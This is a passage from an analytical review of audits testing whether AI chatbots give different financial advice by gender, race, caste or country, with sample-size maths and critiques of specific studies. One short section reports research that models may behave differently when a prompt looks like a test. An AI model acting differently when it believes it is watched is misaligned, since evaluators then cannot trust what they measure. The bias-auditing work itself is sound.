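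A prompt can assign the model an identity as an adviser and also describe the client. In one of their tests, Choukhmane and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to act as a financial adviser working in the client's best interest, then listed the client's age, pay and savings. To test for different treatment, a researcher would change the client's identity and keep the adviser's the same.

The audit described so far uses a paired design, in which the two prompts differ in one trait. A conjoint design varies many traits at once, independently of each other, and estimates the effect of each by regression. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, for example, drew 1,000 profiles from 17,496 possible combinations of nine traits. Researchers can use the same answers to compare the effects of gender and risk tolerance, and gender doesn't stand out in the prompt. But the result is an average over an artificial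 population, in which young and old people are equally likely to have dependants. A regression that estimates only one overall effect for gender can also miss a gap that exists only among, say, married people.

### How many answers an audit needs

Choukhmane and colleagues measured how much GPT-5.2's advice varies by chance. They sent each survey respondent's prompt five times and calculated the standard deviation of the five recommended equity shares. The median standard deviation across respondents was 6.5 percentage points. It was 1.6 points when they kept the advice fixed and repeated only its translation into numbers, so most of the variation came from the advice itself.

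Some developers let researchers reduce this randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, but GPT-5.2 has no such option. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers.

With a standard deviation of 6.5 pp, the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 9.2 pp. That is five times the 1.8 pp gender gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, so comparing one answer for a man with one for a woman reveals almost nothing. The number of answers needed in each group is:

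n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gap²

Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The variance is 6.5², or 42.25. For a gap of 1.8 percentage points, n is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 42.25 ÷ 1.8², or about 205.

| True gap in equity share | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 11.5 pp | 5 |
| 5 pp | 27 |
| 1.8 pp (average gap in Foltyn and Olsson) | 205 |
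| 0.54 pp (label effect in Choukhmane and colleagues) | 2,270 |

The label effect is the change in advice caused by an identity label when the rest of the prompt stays the same. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended putting 0.54 percentage points less in diversified stock funds when a prompt began with "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man".

These numbers assume independent answers to a single request with the median amount of noise, and equal noise in both groups. Half of the prompts were noisier than the median, and a standard deviation of 13 pp would require samples four times as large. The formula understates the detectable gap for very small samples. With five answers per group, a more exact calculation gives a gap of about 13 pp.

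Sending one request 410 times would also measure the gap for only one imaginary person. Spreading the answers over many different requests, each sent in both versions, is a better way to estimate an average gap.

A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it would probably detect. Readers can estimate it from a published result by multiplying the standard error by 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The label effect of 0.54 percentage points (pp) had a standard error of 0.15 pp, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.42 pp. Choukhmane and colleagues achieved this precision by simulating 1,000 people and sending a new request for each person every year.

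Small studies can mislead even when they find a significant gap. With five answers per group, an observed gap must exceed about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 1.8 points, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it more than fourfold.

### Multiple comparisons, refusals and wording

An audit that tests many groups and models will find some gaps by luck. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three kinds of decision and three question formats. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. They applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings, and none of the 36 gaps was statistically significant after it. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of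 comparisons. With 36 comparisons, it would raise the sample needed to detect a gap of 1.8 percentage points from 205 to about 425 per group.

Refusals also make groups harder to compare. Salinas and colleagues used names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race. Suppose a model answers every man but refuses 10% of women, and recommends an average of 60% in stocks to the women it does answer. The missing answers could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the true average for women could be between 54% and 64%. An audit should therefore report refusals separately for each group, also because refusing one group more often is itself a difference in treatment. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, only 0.04% of answers could not be turned into a number, and they replaced those with the median for the same race and gender.

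Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested which pronouns six open models used for people with various physical traits. When a prompt mentioned gender or read like a test instruction, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely. Slightly rewording the prompts from earlier studies often changed the measured bias, and sometimes reversed it. Vohra and Ravikiran found that two paraphrases of their hiring instructions made no detectable difference once they had fixed their schedule. But their models were newer and their task was different, so it is hard to say how sensitive financial advice would be to wording. Auditors can find out by using several wordings of each request.

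Asking a model to justify its answer or reason first may also change the gap between groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), asking 18 models to justify their hiring decisions raised the average disparity between groups by 11% in one format and 14% in another. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, the rating gap shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009, though this was an exploratory test. Neither result shows how a gap in equity share would change, but both are a reason to be careful with audits that ask only for a number, since people who ask for advice usually get an explanation too.

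### Prompts that look like tests

An audit that states the user's gender or race in the prompt measures how the model responds to information that most users leave out. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, only 17% of prompts explicitly revealed the writer's gender, and far fewer mentioned race.

Tests that leave out realistic detail can miss differences in treatment. Karvonen and Marks tested models on hiring decisions, with instructions not to discriminate, and found little bias when the prompts were simple. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. A financial audit that gives the model only three simple facts about an investor could also miss a gap, whichever group it favours.

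A model may also behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this could make a problem look smaller than it is, if the model behaves well for the test, or larger, if it behaves badly because nothing real is at stake. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention that the prompt is a test.

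Models are much more likely to recognise a test for bias when they see the cases together. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 0% when they saw the applications one at a time. This is a reason to send each version of a request for financial advice separately, as most audits do. But those applications signalled race and gender only through names, and a much more conspicuous statement such as "I am Black" might reveal the test even in a single request.

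### What a null result establishes

An audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. Its confidence interval shows how large a gap is still plausible. When Choukhmane and colleagues compared "I am Black" with "I am White", the recommended share in diversified stock funds changed by 0.03 percentage points (pp), with a standard error of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.38 pp, so an average effect as large as the 0.54 pp for gender is unlikely. This result covers only explicit statements of race in one model. They caution that developers may have trained the model to ignore such statements, and that names or dialect could still affect its advice.

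A stronger approach is to decide in advance the largest gap that would be harmless, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for a ranking of four applicants, using a limit of 0.067 positions from an earlier study. In hiring, after collecting extra data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. In lending, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 0.132 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of the size they were looking for.

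They also checked their method by adding artificial gaps to the data. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. An audit of financial advice could do the same by subtracting 2 percentage points from every equity share recommended to women and checking whether the estimated gap grows by 2 points.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a model recommended 3 percentage points more stock to young women than to young men, and 3 points less to older women than to older men, an audit with equal numbers of each group would find an average gender gap of zero. Detecting these gaps requires comparing men and women separately in each age group, with about 74 answers per gender in each comparison.

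## Experiments that state gender or race and ask for a portfolio

Three research teams published counterfactual audits of investment advice in 2026, and their findings on gender differ. One team found that models recommend less stock to women than to men, another found a model that recommends more stock to women, and the third found that the pattern depended on the chatbot.

### One word changed in 33 models

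In the broadest of the three audits, Foltyn and Olsson asked 33 widely used models from five vendors for investment advice, using prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds than men.

The gap persisted across vendors, older and newer generations, and simpler and more complex models, so one company's training methods are unlikely to be the cause. A shared cause is more plausible, and the obvious candidate is the training text. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, and a good deal of it describes women as cautious investors. The experiment did not test this explanation, but its results suggest that switching to another vendor or a newer model would not have reliably avoided the gap.

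Individual models may differ in ways the average doesn't show. Detecting a gap of 1.8 percentage points takes about 205 answers for each gender, which is only six or seven per model when spread over 33 models. An audit can therefore estimate the average well but provide little information about the chatbot a particular person uses.

A gap this small matters only if it recurs in the same direction for years. If stocks earn 4% a year more than the alternative, a woman who followed this advice and invested a lump sum for 40 years would end up with about 2.7% less, on average, than a man who did the same, but she would also have taken less risk.

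### Three models choosing from a menu

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, a study from Bond University, gave the models far more information. Each prompt told the model to act as a financial adviser and described a client with $200,000 to invest. One client, Michael Anderson, is a self-employed 28-year-old who earns $300,000 a year, has no dependants and an aggressive risk tolerance, and wants a house deposit in five years. The model had to recommend one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks and the rest in bonds. The prompt listed each portfolio's expected annual return (5.5%, 7% and 9%) and worst past loss (16%, 34% and 50%).

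Every prompt conveyed the client's gender and ethnicity through a name rather than an explicit label. In the published example, the pronoun "he" also confirms the gender. Michael and Sarah Anderson stood for White clients, Jamal and Keisha Washington for Black clients, Carlos and Sofia Rodriguez for Hispanic clients, and Yichen and Mei Wang for Asian clients. Because each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name, nobody can separate a model's response to the group from its response to that particular name.

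The researchers sent 1,000 client profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each. That produced 15,000 recommendations and no refusals. They estimated the effect of each fact about the client and reported most effects as odds ratios.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For one 45-year-old man, the estimated chance that Claude would pick the 90% portfolio was 17.1%, so the odds were 17.1 ÷ 82.9, or 0.206. For a woman with the same profile, the chance was 22.9% and the odds were 0.297. Dividing 0.297 by 0.206 gives an odds ratio of 1.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that gender made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that women got more cautious portfolios than men.

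An odds ratio can sound larger than the change in probability it describes. A ratio of 1.44 raises a 50% chance to 59%, but a 1% chance only to 1.4%. Gender therefore matters most for clients who are about equally likely to be given either of two portfolios.

Financial facts decided most of the recommendations. The researchers measured each fact's importance by how much worse their predictions of the answers became without it. For Claude, risk tolerance scored 4,987, time horizon 4,533, age 287 and gender 15. Raising a client's income from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by ten for GPT 5.5 and by about three for Claude.

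The models' recommendations also differed. GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended more cautious portfolios for clients saving for education than for clients saving for retirement, while Claude recommended riskier ones. Averaged over all the profiles, the recommended share in stocks was 51% for GPT 5.5, 53% for Gemini and 58% for Claude. On average, a client who followed Claude's advice instead of GPT 5.5's would therefore have put about $14,000 more of the $200,000 into stocks.

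Gender and ethnicity had much smaller effects. The table gives the estimated chance of the 90% portfolio for a client who is 45, single and salaried, earns $300,000, has a moderate risk tolerance and is investing for retirement over 30 years.

| Client | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 3.9% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| White woman | 4.3% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Black man | 3.6% | 28.5% | 18.4% |
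| Hispanic man | 2.9% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Asian man | 3.2% | 27.8% | 17.2% |

Claude's higher figure for women was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.20 to 1.73. The odds ratios for women were also above 1 for Gemini (1.26) and GPT 5.5 (1.11), but chance could explain both. Only Gemini showed a significant effect of ethnicity. Compared with White clients, its odds ratios were 0.69 for Black clients, 0.67 for Asian clients and 0.63 for Hispanic clients. For all three groups, the probabilities in the table are less than four-fifths of the White figure, a threshold used in US discrimination law.

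Moving from the 60% portfolio to the 90% one adds 30 percentage points of stock, so Claude's 5.8-percentage-point increase in the chance of that move raises this client's average equity share by about 1.7 percentage points. That is about as large as the gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, but in the opposite direction. Gemini's effect lowers the average share by 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points for the three non-White groups. The researchers chose this client because the profile lies near a border, where small effects are easiest to see. The difference would be smaller for most of the 1,000 profiles.

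### More answers about the same clients

The effects for Claude and Gemini are less certain than the published figures suggest. The May preprint of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* reported that neither gender nor ethnicity significantly influenced the recommendations. The preprint used one answer per profile from each model. On 28 May the researchers sent the same 1,000 profiles four more times, and the journal version in June reported both effects.

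Each model gave five recommendations for each client profile. All five were identical for 92% of profiles with Gemini, 89% with GPT 5.5 and 83% with Claude. Yet the regressions for individual models treat the five answers about a client as independent observations. Asking a model about Michael Anderson five times shows how consistent its advice to him is, but adds little evidence about how it treats men in general.

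In the worst case, where the repeats added no information, the true standard errors would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as those in the study. The probability of seeing a gender effect as large as Claude's by chance would then rise from about 0.01% to 8%. But the nine facts in the regression already explain some of the agreement between repeats. Only the correlation that remains after accounting for those facts would make the study's standard errors too small, and the study does not report it. A standard correction for repeated measurements suggests that Claude's gender effect would stay significant unless this correlation was above roughly 0.5.

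Gemini's ethnicity effect is much more fragile, since a remaining correlation of 0.02 would make it non-significant. The researchers also ran six tests, covering two traits in each of three models, but adjusted only for the two tests within each model. Adjusting for all six would raise Gemini's p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if ethnicity made no difference) from 0.035 to about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05.

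A further run supports this reading. The researchers asked Gemini about each profile once more with its temperature set to zero, and the estimated effects of ethnicity were larger than before but not statistically significant. They attributed this to the smaller number of answers. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the larger sample only had more answers about the same clients. Drawing 4,000 new profiles from the 17,496 possible ones would have told them much more than four repeats of the old ones.

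One part of the analysis did allow for the repeats. It pooled the three models and found no significant difference in how they responded to gender or to ethnicity. However, the test could reliably detect only large differences. The study therefore does not establish whether Claude and GPT 5.5 differ in how they treat women, even though Claude's gender effect was significant and GPT 5.5's was not.

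### Seven free chatbots and a family of four

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, which are the versions most people use. They ran the tests within one week of August 2025 and published the results in the *Journal of Financial Planning* in June 2026. They asked each chatbot about three situations, then changed the race or gender of the person described. They compared a White man, a White woman and a Black man, but did not include a Black woman.

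*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), an article from the University of Georgia, where two of the researchers work, describes the three prompts. In one, the researchers asked how much a 30-year-old should keep for emergencies if they work full time, earn $100,000 before tax, have an unemployed spouse and two children, and live in a house with no mortgage. In another, the same family had $300,000 to invest and a low risk tolerance. In the third, the researchers asked how much of their savings a retired couple could safely withdraw each year.

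The recommended emergency fund ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, depending on the chatbot. Chatbots that all followed the usual rule of three to six months' essential spending could produce almost all of this variation. If a chatbot assumed that the family spends $6,250 a month on essentials, the rule would give a range of $18,750 to $37,500.

Claude recommended a reserve of $37,500 regardless of who headed the household. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for the White woman and the Black man than for the White man. Swarn Chatterjee suggested to Peat that a model might recommend a larger reserve for a minority man on the assumption that he would take longer to find a new job. That would be statistical discrimination, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the Black man's job was less secure.

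Investment advice varied more. Gemini declined to suggest a portfolio and told the family to consult a professional. White reports in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* that the other six recommended putting between 15% and 40% in stocks.

DeepSeek produced the most striking difference between groups. Quartz (2026), a business news site, reports that DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for the household headed by a Black man and 30% for each of the White households. Peat adds that DeepSeek gave the Black household no cash, which leaves at most 25% for stocks and alternative assets such as property. *AI can help build wealth. But it can also be disastrously wrong* (Silverio, 2026) reports that the Black household's stock share was half that of the White households.

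It isn't clear which household got the better advice. A portfolio with 75% in bonds is a conventional answer for someone with a low risk tolerance, but a 30-year-old with decades of pay ahead can usually take the risk of holding more stock. Pay was the same in every version, and the right portfolio, whichever it was, should have been the same for all three households.

Meta AI, by contrast, recommended the most stock to the Black man's household and the most bonds to the White woman's. Another chatbot had recommended the least stock to the Black household.

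The accounts conflict on retirement withdrawals. Peat reports that all seven chatbots recommended taking 4% a year, whoever was asking. White reports that two recommended 5%, and Quartz reports that two recommended 5% to some groups but not others. On savings of $1 million, the difference between 4% and 5% would be $10,000 a year.

### Whether chance could explain the chatbots' differences

Cude and colleagues describe giving each chatbot the same prompt for each situation and then changing the race or gender. Neither their summary of the design nor the press accounts mention repeating any prompt. If each version was entered only once, every reported difference between groups is based on one answer per group.

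The measurements of GPT-5.2 indicate how much answers can differ by chance. The difference between two answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 9.2 pp, so a difference of up to 18 pp would be unremarkable. DeepSeek's difference in bonds was 45 pp, almost five times that standard deviation. If DeepSeek's answers varied as little as GPT-5.2's, chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

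But nobody measured how much DeepSeek's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. A chatbot may have several stock answers for a cautious family, such as one made up mostly of bonds and another that spreads the money over bonds, cash and other assets. Switching between them would change the bond share by far more than 18 percentage points. Both White households got 30%, but two matching answers are only weak evidence that the answers are stable.

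The number of comparisons also matters. Six chatbots, four types of asset and three pairs of households gave 72 differences, and news reports naturally focus on the largest. DeepSeek's difference of 45 pp was still worth checking. Only five answers per version would have been enough to confirm it, even if DeepSeek's answers varied two and a half times as much as GPT-5.2's.

For emergency savings, the direction of the differences is more informative than their size. If the answers varied only by chance, with no ties, any one chatbot would give the White man the lowest of the three figures a third of the time. If all six chatbots other than Claude varied this way, three or more would give him the lowest figure about 32% of the time, so this result would be no evidence of bias. If only ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek varied, all three would give him the lowest figure about 4% of the time. The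 agreement between these three chatbots is therefore suggestive at best.

The study gives good reason to think that the choice of chatbot matters, since a family that followed one instead of another could have held more than twice as much stock. Its evidence that chatbots treat people differently by race or gender is much weaker, but the differences it reports are worth testing with repeated prompts, starting with DeepSeek's.

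### Why the studies disagree about women

The three audits differ in almost every feature that could affect the result.

| | Foltyn and Olsson | *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* | Cude and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 33 from five vendors | GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | Seven free chatbots |
| Sign of gender | The word "man" or "woman" | A name | A description of the head of household |
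| Facts about the investor | Few in some prompts, more in others | Nine, including risk tolerance | Age, family, income and low risk tolerance |
| Form of the answer | Percentage in equity funds | One of three portfolios | Percentage in each type of asset |
| Women compared with men | 1.8 pp less in equity funds | Riskier from Claude, no clear difference from the others | More bonds from Meta AI, the same bond share from DeepSeek |

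A difference of 1.8 pp is too small to move most clients from a 60% portfolio to a 90% one, so the fixed menu could explain why a small gap disappears. But it should not reverse the gap. Suppose a model in effect settles on an equity share, with the same random variation as GPT-5.2, and then picks the nearest portfolio. If a man has a 17.1% chance of getting the 90% portfolio, his underlying recommendation would be about 69% equity. Lowering that by 1.8 pp for a woman would cut her chance to 11%. With Claude, the chance instead rose to 22.9% for women.

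The stated risk tolerance explains more, because a model that is given it has less to infer from gender. The gap Foltyn and Olsson found shrank when the prompts gave more detailed information, and a rational adviser with a good questionnaire would keep only about a fifth of it, or 0.36 percentage points. The menu experiment was unlikely to detect a difference that small, so its results for GPT 5.5 and Gemini fit this explanation well. But the explanation predicts a gap close to zero, so it does not account for a gap in which women get riskier portfolios.

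Cude and colleagues' prompts also stated a low risk tolerance, and Meta AI still recommended more bonds to the White woman's household than to the others. With so few answers, this difference may have been due to chance. If it was real, stating the client's risk tolerance does not always remove the gap.

The models also changed between the studies. Foltyn and Olsson published in February 2026, and the Bond researchers tested each developer's most capable models in May. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended 0.54 pp less stock when a prompt began with "I am a woman". GPT 5.5 showed no clear gender effect with the menu. Those two results would fit a gap that fades as models improve, but Foltyn and Olsson found that the gap persisted across generations. The newest models could still differ from earlier ones, but the Bond researchers did not ask theirs for a free allocation,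 so the results can't be compared directly.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* acknowledges that names are a weaker signal of gender than the word "woman". A weaker signal should shrink a gap without reversing it, as should the stated risk tolerance.

If the effect is real, something else must explain why Claude gave women riskier portfolios. Training against stereotypes may have overcorrected. Karvonen and Marks found a similar effect in hiring, where models given realistic details favoured Black and female candidates. But overcorrection should also have helped non-White clients, and Gemini gave them more cautious portfolios. Or Claude may have considered that women live longer, which is a modest reason to hold more stock. The prompts asked only for the letter of a portfolio, so there is no reasoning to examine.

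The effect may also come from only some clients. A woman who says she has an aggressive risk tolerance contradicts a stereotype, and a model might treat her statement as stronger evidence than the same words from a man. The regression estimated a single gender effect across all clients, so it could not show whether the effect varied among them, but the data are public and anyone could check.

The reversal may well be due to chance, given how the study counted its repeats, but chance is a poor explanation for the lack of a clear gap against women. Even if the standard errors were 2.2 times as large, the plausible range for Claude's odds ratio would run from 0.96 to 2.17. At the lower end, women would get very slightly more cautious portfolios than men. The range would start at 0.75 for Gemini and 0.58 for GPT 5.5, so a meaningful gap against women is still possible for those two models.

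The evidence that models recommend less stock to women is broader, since it covers 33 models and the separate experiment on GPT-5.2 found a smaller gap in the same direction. The evidence that they recommend more stock to women comes from one model, one set of names and one style of prompt. The two results also apply to different users. A woman who gives her gender and little else can expect slightly more cautious advice than a man, at least from the models that Foltyn and Olsson tested. If she also states her risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, the best estimates don't show more cautious advice, and those four facts will affect her portfolio far more than her gender does.

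A single experiment could test most of these explanations. The Bond researchers propose leaving out one financial fact at a time and asking for a percentage instead of a choice from a menu. Also comparing names with the words "man" and "woman" would give eight versions of each prompt. With 205 answers per gender for each version, the experiment would need 3,280 answers per model, fewer than the 5,000 the researchers have already collected from each.

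## Experiments in which the model estimates a person's wealth or risk appetite

When facts are missing, a model may estimate that a woman has less money or less appetite for risk than a man. It can then give her different advice while applying the same rule to both. An experiment that records only the recommended portfolio can't show whether this happened or whether the model treats people with the same finances differently.

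Researchers can directly examine what a model assumes about a person's wealth or risk appetite by asking it to write the assumption down. For a real user, an estimate of savings would also be easier to judge than a recommended portfolio, because the user's savings are a matter of fact, while experts disagree about how much stock someone should hold.

### What GPT-4o assumed about people in India

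For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Kriti Mahajan asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to give financial advice to invented people in India. GPT-4o also estimated each person's current wealth, monthly income and savings, and what these three amounts would be if the person followed the advice. The profiles gave gender and age, and most also gave education and employment, but none contained an amount of money. Of the 31,734 answers, 1,404 come from these basic profiles, 7,020 from profiles that could also state a caste, and 23,310 from profiles that named one of 777 districts.

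With the basic profiles, GPT-4o assigned men 60.1% more than otherwise identical women before any advice, an average of 264,700 rupees against 165,400. After the advice, it assigned men 386,900 rupees and women 263,600, a gap of 46.8%. The gap shrank as a percentage but grew in rupees, from 99,300 to 123,300, because the estimated gain from the advice was 122,200 for men and 98,200 for women.

These totals combine wealth, savings and one month's income, although savings are normally part of wealth. The percentages use the women's average as the base. If they used the men's average, the initial gap would be 37.5%.

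### Where the headline percentages come from

A few very large estimates push up the averages. The median estimate before advice was 25,000 rupees for women and 27,000 for men, a gap of only 8%. The largest estimates were for old people, and so was the largest gap Mahajan reports for any single age. People aged 70 are one of thirteen age groups in the basic profiles, but they account for more than a quarter of the initial gap. Among 25-year-olds, GPT-4o assigned women slightly more than men.

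| Profiles | Men's lead before advice | Men's lead after advice |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, no district (average) | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| All ages, no district (median) | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Age 70, no district (average) | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| Age 25, no district (average) | −3.6% | 3.6% |
| Age 25, district named (average) | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The most striking result is that the gap after advice fell from 46.8% to 7.9% when the profile named a district, but age also affects this comparison, because every profile that named a district described a 25-year-old. Among 25-year-olds whose profiles named no district, the gap was 3.6%, which could easily be due to chance. The data therefore don't support Mahajan's suggestion that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it does not know where someone lives.

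A separate table of averages in the same paper implies different percentages. Adding up its figures for wealth, income and savings gives a gap of about 48% before advice and 38% after it for the basic profiles. For the profiles with districts, the gap is 46% before advice and 47% after it, instead of 2.5% and 7.9%.

The paper does not explain the difference. For the districts, it seems to arise because the table of averages includes about 14,000 answers for 18-year-old women with no matching men. A group of women in which 55% are 18 and the rest are 25 reproduces the table's averages for women almost exactly, while the men's averages are the same in both places. The 7.9% figure compares matched pairs, so it is probably right. No such explanation is available for the basic profiles, where the two tables differ even in the average for men and women combined. Those tables therefore cannot be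 based on the same set of answers, and the initial gap could be 48% or 60%.

The best evidence of different treatment comes from the monthly incomes GPT-4o estimated for 25-year-olds whose district was given, a comparison of 11,655 matched pairs. The model estimated similar starting incomes for men (10,000 rupees) and women (9,300 rupees), but predicted that its advice would raise the men's income by 9,800 rupees and the women's by 7,300.

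### Caste and the topics of the advice

Indian law recognizes several disadvantaged groups. The Scheduled Castes are the communities once called "untouchable", the Scheduled Tribes are indigenous peoples, and the Other Backward Classes are a large set of other disadvantaged communities. Everyone else belongs to the General category.

After advice, GPT-4o assigned people from the Other Backward Classes 72,600 rupees less than people in the General category (about a quarter less). The gap was 114,000 rupees for the Scheduled Castes and 113,100 for the Scheduled Tribes, around two-fifths in each case. Once Mahajan controlled for the other facts in the profile, people whose caste was not stated got about the same as the General category, so GPT-4o in effect treated them as members of the most advantaged group. Stating caste did not shrink the gender gap, which was 49.4% after advice in this part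 of the data.

The content of the advice also differed. Answers mentioned government programmes 34% of the time for people in the General category, 56% for the Other Backward Classes, 71% for the Scheduled Castes and 74% for the Scheduled Tribes. The search terms used to count these mentions mostly name programmes open to any caste, such as basic bank accounts and small-business loans, although India reserves some programmes for the last three groups, and mentioning those can be useful.

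The profiles with districts are again the most informative for gender, because in them GPT-4o assumed nearly equal resources for men and women. It mentioned stocks or other risky assets in 42.9% of answers to men and 33.5% of answers to women. Loans and debt came up in 10.6% of answers to men and 19.6% of answers to women, and husbands, wives or other family in 1.9% and 8.9%. Differences in assumed wealth can hardly explain these gaps.

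In one of Mahajan's examples, GPT-4o suggested that a man look for work in shops or hotels and that the matching woman train in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts. A second language model compared the answers in each pair and labeled about 96% of the basic pairs as biased. Human reviewers checked 200 of its judgments and agreed with 97% of them.

That 96% is hard to interpret without a baseline. GPT-4o answered each prompt once, and two answers to the same prompt also differ, sometimes in substance. If the judge had compared two answers to the same man, it might have found "bias" there too. The wording of answers to men and women had a similarity score of 0.44, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, but this score also lacks a baseline.

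### Right about a region, wrong about a person

An invented person has no true wealth, so Mahajan checked GPT-4o's estimates against real data about places. Across Indian states, the estimates had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.89 with economic output per person, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was weaker across districts, where the estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.45 with the average brightness of lights at night, a common stand-in for economic activity.

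This check cannot show whether the gender gap is accurate, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are at the right level. If GPT-4o had halved its estimate for every woman in India, the women's estimates would have correlated just as strongly with regional output.

Mahajan also treats the higher estimates for men and for the General category as a sign that the data are plausible, because Indian household surveys show the same pattern, and then reports the same differences as bias. Both readings can be right. If the group averages are accurate, the model's guesses are statistical discrimination rather than a false stereotype, but they are still wrong for many individuals. Suppose a 25-year-old woman in a poor district earns 60,000 rupees a month and mentions only her age and where she lives. A model that assumes she earns 10,000 may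 tell her to open a basic bank account and save a little each month. That advice would suit most of her neighbours but not her, and she can't tell why unless the answer includes the assumed income.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has released several generations of models since, so the size of these gaps may have changed. Newer evidence shows that models still infer wealth and act on it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examined thirteen models working as personal agents, programs that carry out tasks such as choosing flights for a user. When the agents could see the user's financial profile, the price of the flights they chose depended on the user's wealth. When they had only the user's emails, the price gap was on average a third as large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was $175 after the model had opened two emails and $91 when it could read the whole inbox. When the agents could see only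 subject lines, none of the thirteen models showed a significant gap.

The experiment shows that a user who leaves a profile blank may still reveal the same information elsewhere. It was about wealth, not gender or caste, so it does not update the Indian figures.

### Scoring risk appetite when the facts are given

Models need to assume much less when the prompt contains the relevant facts and a rule for weighing them. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a points system for risk tolerance that covers 16 features, including age, income, debt, emergency savings and investment knowledge. Being under 30 adds two points, for example, and having debts above 40% of assets subtracts two. Totals run from −14 for the most cautious investor to 28 for the most aggressive.

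Each of the 1,720 profiles also included a name, a gender and one of ten countries, none of which earns points. A model that followed the rule would so give profiles with the same finances the same score, whatever the country. The table shows how far each model departed from that, averaged over cautious, moderate and aggressive investors.

| Model | Lowest-scoring country | Highest-scoring country | Gap between countries | Men's average minus women's |
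|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | China | Indonesia | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | China | Indonesia | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Singapore | Nigeria | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Australia | Nigeria | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Australia | Nigeria | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | India | Nigeria | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | India | Nigeria | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Small | Australia | Brazil | 0.76 | −0.07 |

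Five of the eight models gave Nigerians the highest scores. Chawla and colleagues had set out to test the opposite stereotype, that people from populous countries with limited banking have a low appetite for risk. They write in their abstract that GPT-4o gave higher scores to Nigerians and Indonesians, but on average over the three groups it placed Nigeria only fifth of the ten countries, just below Singapore.

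All these gaps are small on a 42-point scale, and most would change the advice only for someone near the border between two risk categories. The averages are published without standard errors, so it is unclear how many of the gaps are more than chance. Chawla and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models' inconsistency violates AI and finance regulations. The figures better support their country analysis, which finds that no country is systematically disadvantaged.

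Gender made almost no difference overall. Gaps within single countries reached one point, but with men scoring higher in some cases and women in others, and each average for moderate investors seems to be based on only 20 profiles. Llama 3.1 had the most consistent pattern. Among moderate investors, it scored men half a point higher than women on average, and higher in eight of the ten countries, but among aggressive investors it scored women slightly higher.

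The models' general errors were far larger than any gap between groups. Cautious investors should have scored −5 on average, but the models gave them between 2 and 8. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small placed the average cautious investor above the cautious range. For someone who cannot afford to lose money, that error is a greater risk than the differences between nationalities.

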